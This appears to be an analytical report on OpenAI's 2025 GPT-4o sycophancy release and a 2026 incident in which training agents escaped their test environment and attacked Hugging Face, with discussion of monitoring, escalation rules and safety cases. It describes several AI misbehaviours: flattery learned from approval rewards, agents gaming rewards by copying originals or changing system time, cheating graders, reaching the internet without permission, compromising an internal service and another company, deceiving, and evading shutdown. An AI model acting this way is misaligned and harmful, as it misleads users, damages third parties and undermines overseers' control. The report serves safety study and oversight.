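Developers also choose what to publish, and they have less reason to write about failed or embarrassing deployments, although these two teams were fairly open. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), by researchers involved in Oralytics, MiWaves and an earlier trial called HeartSteps, deliberately draws on failures as well as successes. But the three trials share some people and methods, so they are not independent evidence that other organisations would do as well.

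The fault rates are therefore weak evidence of how RL will perform in the next building or clinic. The operating practices are easier to transfer because a default controller, a switch that needs a person to turn RL back on, and an agreed list of contacts do not depend on a particular algorithm. These practices still need testing in each new setting. A hospital can copy the automatic fallback, for example, but it would have to show that staff could treat patients safely while it was in use.

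## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: reward signals and the decision to release

The cooling plant had energy meters and the toothbrush recorded seconds of brushing, so both teams could measure roughly what they wanted. No instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer was good for the person who read it, so developers train language models on several imperfect signals at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations of what had gone wrong.

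### Combining reward signals

OpenAI's second and longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains each update. Engineers take a model trained on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers, and then apply RL with several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

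OpenAI did not give the formula. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to sell homemade candles. The main signal, which rates accuracy and helpfulness, gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5. A second signal, which predicts whether she will click "thumbs up", gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

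candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one when w is above 0.375. Suppose two teams each add a signal with a weight of 0.2, and both signals favour flattery to the same degree. When each team tests its own change, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. When the company combines the changes, the total weight is 0.4 and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64.

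Approval needs much less weight when the main signal gives the replies similar scores. If those scores had been 0.80 and 0.76, a weight of 0.08 on approval would have been enough. Scores are most likely to be this close on questions about feelings or relationships, which have no correct answer to check.

OpenAI's account resembles the two-team case. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such clicks as a regular part of its training, so it is unclear how much of this signal was new. A Reward Report would have recorded the old and new weights on the reward signals.

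In its first explanation, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss later effects, because a person may approve of flattering advice immediately and regret following it months later.

### From a small preference to a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how RL from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a slight bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If agreeing with a user's false belief always earns d more reward than correcting it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd).

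Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before RL, and d is 1. With the same reward function, the model agrees about 40% of the time after RL if β is 1, and 83% if β is 3.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a bias is, using factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

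Other research suggests that approval is only part of the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Deference to a claim in the prompt was present before any fine-tuning. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was mostly absent at that stage, but appeared in every model that had been through later training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also finds that sycophancy rises over the whole of training, but does not find the preference stage mainly responsible. Some forms rose sharply earlier, during fine-tuning on example answers. Both papers tested other companies' models, so they do not rule out OpenAI's reward signals as a cause, but each GPT-4o update involved new fine-tuning as well as RL.

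### The checks before release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a partly independent account. For the New York Times, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI released the one known internally as HH.

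OpenAI describes four kinds of check that applied to such an update:

| Check | What it could measure | What it could miss | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality on fixed sets of prompts | Sycophancy, for which there was no release test | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Whether the model felt right in conversation | How often a problem would occur among users | Some said the model felt slightly off |
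| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Harm to an ordinary user from excessive agreement | No reported obstacle |
| Trial on a small share of users (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between responses, and usage | Whether users were better off | Users liked the model |

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned either into a test that a release had to pass. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

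The trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the reward. If a model learns in training to win approval by flattery, it will score well on a test that counts approval. The testers were the only people in the process who could notice the flattery and object.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because some testers had a bad feeling about it, even though its test results were good. OpenAI says it launched the update because trial users responded positively. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision.

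The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the release. If that is right, the company had a more specific warning than the testers' concerns about tone and style.

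In either case, the testers had to justify a delay, and the people who wanted to launch did not have to explain what the testers had noticed. In the cooling project, by contrast, Trane could turn off the policy without proving a recommendation wrong. OpenAI could have delayed the April update until someone had identified and measured the problem, although stopping a chatbot update over every complaint about tone would be impractical.

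### Detection and rollback

Users found the problem almost at once. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The two accounts and the date of the first post give this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout, and chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality". |
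| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. |
| Monday 28 April | It begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | It publishes its first explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes the second. |

Changing the system prompt was quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that prompts affect behaviour less than further training does. The rollback was slower because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

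OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot account for a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

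### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even if an A/B test looked good;
- add an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates before release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy to the release checks;
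- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among default personalities. It had introduced the personalities by November 2025.

OpenAI measured sycophancy for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two related tests, one for unhealthy emotional attachment and one for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Both used deliberately difficult cases. On a scale where 1 means that no response broke the rules, the August version of the default model scored 0.507 on the first test and 0.273 on the second. An updated version released on 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. The tests did not exist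 when the August version launched, so OpenAI learned of its low scores only afterwards.

By November, both tests were part of the review before each release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Whether a poor result can stop a launch is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it scored slightly worse on both tests than the October version. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a decline on self-harm tests compared with GPT-5.2 Instant. The score on the standard test fell from 0.936 to 0.884, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant anyway, noting that experiments with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

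As in April 2025, a trial on users was reassuring when other evidence was not. The later trial was better evidence because it looked for harmful responses instead of counting approval. But such responses are rare and the trials are small, and OpenAI had warned in November that the estimates have wide error bars. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant do not give a score at which OpenAI would block a launch, or mention an alpha phase or the impressions of hands-on testers.

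OpenAI did announce at least one subtle change, which followed complaints that GPT-5 was too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes a notice that the model would become warmer and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The notice gave no figures. The commercial pressure behind such changes continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end.

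### Whether sycophancy fell

OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. On its offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so some improvement was likely, as with the AI Clinician's four hazards. The safety sections of the later system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant do not report a sycophancy score, so the public cannot follow the trend.

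An outside audit supports the direction of the change. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions. Two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, and the GPT-4o they tested was a later version than HH.

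Kirgis and colleagues also found that the models behaved differently through the API, which researchers normally use, than in the chat window. For GPT-4o, bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API. When they repeated a test on the same interface two months later, the result reversed. An outsider who tests a model once may therefore learn little about how it will later behave with users.

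Across the industry, the evidence of progress is weaker. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found all the models it plotted sycophantic, with no significant trend by release date since 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and found that they were often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy but made some replies too cold. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the check for coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when users complained about GPT-5.

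### A bad reward or a bad release process

On one reading, the main fault was technical. OpenAI gave user approval too much influence, and the model learned to flatter. The company's own investigation and the analysis by Shapira and colleagues both support this reading. The remedy would be a better reward, perhaps with the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose for agreeing with false beliefs. They have not tested that penalty in full training, and it needs software that can reliably recognise agreement.

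The other reading is that the main fault was in the release process. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI concedes that it should have paid the testers more attention.

The reward signal led HH to flatter people, but the process that released it to hundreds of millions of users seems the more important fault. OpenAI keeps experimenting with reward signals and acknowledges that each has its quirks, so it should expect some candidates to turn out badly. A new reward would fix the flattery but might introduce another fault that no evaluation covers. One possible remedy is to give more weight to testers' judgement. Another is to test for sycophancy, which might have given OpenAI a measured reason to stop HH, so that it would not have had to choose between measurements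 and judgement.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. OpenAI could retrain HH without the thumbs-up signal, changing nothing else. If the flattery disappeared, the signal would have been the main technical cause, but if much of it remained, the other changes or the fine-tuning would account for more of the problem. OpenAI could also run its later sycophancy test on HH to see whether it would have caught the problem.

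To judge the release process, an investigator would need the testers' messages from before the launch and a record of earlier releases. Overruling the testers was understandable if they had called every update slightly off, but a serious error if they rarely objected and were usually right. OpenAI holds all of this evidence, along with the reward weights and the full trial results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries could check parts of the company's account with employees but could not rerun the training. The next section covers how OpenAI handled warnings during its 2026 training runs, which is another test of its promise to act on them.

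## OpenAI's 2026 training runs: warnings, escalation and the Hugging Face incident

The clearest warning OpenAI acknowledges about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o came from testers who found the model slightly off. In 2026, OpenAI staff had much more specific warnings about some newer models. The problems arose in research models during RL training and testing, rather than in a released product. That July, AI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

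An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, ran in the same tests with reduced safeguards and played a smaller part. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from these two documents, so it is OpenAI's own account of its conduct.

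### From training to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI starts RL training runs for several research models. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a test of hacking ability. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop. |
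| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, which starts stopping the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
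| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public. |
| 25 July | It stops all training and use of Internal Model 1. |

The break-in began more than six weeks after the team's observation in late May, and two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

### Who held each warning

The team that noticed the agent in late May had the earliest known warning. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The team could have asked to pause the run, or asked security staff to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information. OpenAI needs better reporting if the team told nobody, but a different remedy if the team told someone who did nothing.

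The responders on 27 June knew more, having traced the alert to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws, and linked it to the message board. The on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation but advised that this was not required. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice, but they may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts and taken this one for normal activity. The responders' findings apparently did not reach the leaders, who were still unaware of the message board eight days later. OpenAI also left this alert out of the 16-event timeline in its summary, so someone who read only the summary would learn about the late-May observation but not about the decision to let the test continue.

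By 5 July, responders had evidence of a serious compromise, including an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They removed credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI then restarted the tests within two days, although it could have waited until someone had explained why the agents were behaving this way. The repairs did not change the models, and agents regained access to the internet on 8 July.

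Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was a public warning. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI could have searched its own records for a connection, though at that point it had no particular reason to suspect its own agents. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found they were investigating some of the same stolen credentials.

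All three alerts came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI does not discuss whether weekend staffing made a difference, but an assessor would want to know, as they would about holiday staffing for the data fault that began over Thanksgiving in the toothbrushing trial.

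Stopping the models took even longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. To halt a model everywhere, a company needs a complete list of where it is running.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another task, the instructions required a social-media post to show a particular time, but the agent's interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the test machine, changed the time and again received a positive reward.

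OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to Internal Model 1. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common.

Some of the tasks were faulty. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. OpenAI did not intend the task to be impossible, and says it is difficult to check every problem at the scale of its training. If the reward depends only on finishing, faults like this can teach an agent to break the rules, because it can get full reward that way and none for reporting that the task is broken.

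Impossible tasks probably also contributed to the July attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, but OpenAI let some agents work on them for far longer than its commercial products allow, to measure the limits of their ability.

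The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little to prevent attacks by agents that already have them and are trying to satisfy a grader.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI. Their assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, so the company's conclusions about the models rest partly on outside work.

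The rewards in training could plausibly have led to the behaviour in July, but OpenAI has not demonstrated this. It writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". It could test the link by retraining a version of the model without the faulty tasks and comparing the two.

### Pauses and their costs

OpenAI had already paused one model earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how employees tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI withdrew their access, then restored some of it after adding new tests and safeguards. It published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The company could evidently stop a model on early evidence, so its handling of warnings may have varied across the organisation.

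Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. OpenAI announced wider measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned RL run. That run was still on hold when the company published its summary of the incident on 26 August.

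The incident was only one reason for these pauses. The company also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. It is therefore impossible to tell how long the company would have paused because of the incident alone.

OpenAI describes the work as causing "great cost and delays" to its research, but doesn't say how much money or time it has taken. Its most precise estimate is that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also moved staff to safety and security work. In September, the company said it would not go public in 2026 while this work continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

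By December, OpenAI was arguing for shared standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the company said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The argument is reasonable, although it also serves OpenAI's interests, since the company had just paused.

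OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as explaining that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and it did so here. Cancelling the release may have been easier because the previous version was less than a month old.

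### New rules for stopping work

In August, OpenAI set time limits for responding to its monitoring system. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment.

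Under the new rule, staff would need a good reason to continue the evaluation, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a good reason to stop it. Thinking that an alert did not look serious enough would not be a good reason to continue. Since the 27 June alert was genuine, they would have had to pause. Trane had a similar power in the cooling experiments.

However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone has to decide which ones those are. The alert on 27 June might not have qualified. The late-May warning came from people who noticed something odd, so a time limit on automated alerts might not have affected it.

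OpenAI plans to cover such cases by adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The procedure will define severity levels, the behaviour that employees must escalate, and the teams that must respond. It will also set out who can pause work, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Authority to approve restarts is as important as authority to stop work, because the July attack followed a restart. In August, OpenAI was still developing parts of the procedure.

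False alarms could weaken the rule over time. Suppose a laboratory gets ten top-level alerts in a month, one of them genuine, and responders can dismiss six of the nine false ones within half an hour. They would pause work four times, three of them unnecessarily. Managers who see expensive runs stopped unnecessarily may be tempted to narrow the definition of a top-level alert. An auditor could check for this by tracking changes to that definition.

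OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. Another alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and they had already investigated a genuine one two weeks earlier without preventing the break-in.

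### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured arguments that the section on sepsis describes, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

The Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the operational parts of the proposal:

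- Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Both count in that person's performance review.
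- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every run it affects.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out how training had produced the behaviour. Employees would get regular updates and could apply to see the original records. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Once the investigation ended, it would publish its findings and the changes it had made. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Otherwise, a model that had learned to cheat could teach another model to do the same by generating data or grading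 answers for it.

The dissent report is a good way to counter the confirmation bias that affects safety cases, provided its author does not depend on the training team for promotion. The rule about new problems might have made the most difference in May. A safety case for those runs would probably have claimed that agents without permission could not reach the internet. The team's observation contradicted that claim and should have triggered the plan to pause, however minor the incident seemed, though the team would have needed to know about the claim to recognise this.

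The automatic pause would have had no effect on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert and let the evaluation continue. The guidelines cover RL training but not the deployment of models inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The July attack took place during an evaluation, so a safety case written only for training might not have covered it.

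Zvi welcomes the proposal but would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. This seems sensible, because the early warnings reached people well below the senior leaders on OpenAI's list. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation treats near misses much the same way, and counting these attempts would give OpenAI more cases to learn from before anyone was harmed.

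A safety case also has to define what level of risk is acceptable, which is harder when the people at risk have not agreed to take part. Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, argues that a laboratory should train with RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses. Zvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were limited and the laboratory paid for it. Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led to the attack, so Heelan's position is stronger for a company in its place. But no laboratory could give an absolute guarantee, so in practice it would still have to state a probability.

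OpenAI reported some progress on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had begun to use safety cases, and a model now needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release to customers. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

How senior oversight has changed is less clear. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In the November account, the same group "may" review the decisions made at each stage, wording that leaves open which ones it must see.

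### Outside assessors and internal critics

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi considers the arrangement a useful start that falls short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

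OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters more for organisational questions than for technical ones. Records can show what an agent did, but an assessor may need to ask the on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue.

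Escalation also depends on employees' willingness to raise concerns. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned in an open letter that this could discourage others from speaking openly about risk. The company replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, as Financial Express reports in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but either way an assessor could ask other employees, in confidence, whether the dismissals have made them less likely to report a problem.

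### Security, alignment or organisation

The incident looks like a security failure if the main question is how agents left the test environment. In its technical report, OpenAI concentrates on technical lessons and notes that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. In line with this reading, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Better defences are clearly necessary, but by 6 July OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and agents found another way out within two days.

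Altman has stressed alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. He told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Zvi, who quotes the remark, thinks this may have been the main reason for the slowdown. The rewards for exploiting the environment support this reading, but the behaviour also depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI had chosen. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the commercial product's instructions and software. Some agents in July also refused to join the attack.

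David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company reacts to safety problems after they appear and should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. Tom's Hardware reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later failure to shut down an agent (*Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

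Organisational factors best explain why the problem reached another company. OpenAI's staff had evidence of the behaviour two weeks before the break-in and could have stopped the test. But stopping it would not have changed what the models had learned, and they might have caused a similar incident in a later test. The agent that got past the internet restrictions in September did so after OpenAI had introduced its new escalation rules. Faster escalation can limit the harm from a badly trained model, but OpenAI also has to correct the training.

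### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI gave few details in the first days after its disclosure. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July (Fortune, 2026), and the company promised a technical report once it had finished its review. On 29 July, it added that outside experts were helping (OpenAI, 2026). The report appeared about four weeks later and was unusually detailed about the agents.

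The report is much less detailed about the staff than about the agents. Its table of key events lists many of the agents' actions to the minute but omits the late-May observation and the decision on 27 June, which appear only briefly in the main text. OpenAI has not explained whom the first team told, what the on-call staff knew about the agents' earlier behaviour, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Nor has it said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, which would help show whether the advice on 27 June was careless or a reasonable mistake.

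The outside reviews were not designed to answer these questions. METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist them, which can allow a company to keep an expert's findings confidential. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signs of misalignment. An account of that review would need to include the messages that staff sent in late May and on 27 June, or an independent reader's summary of them.
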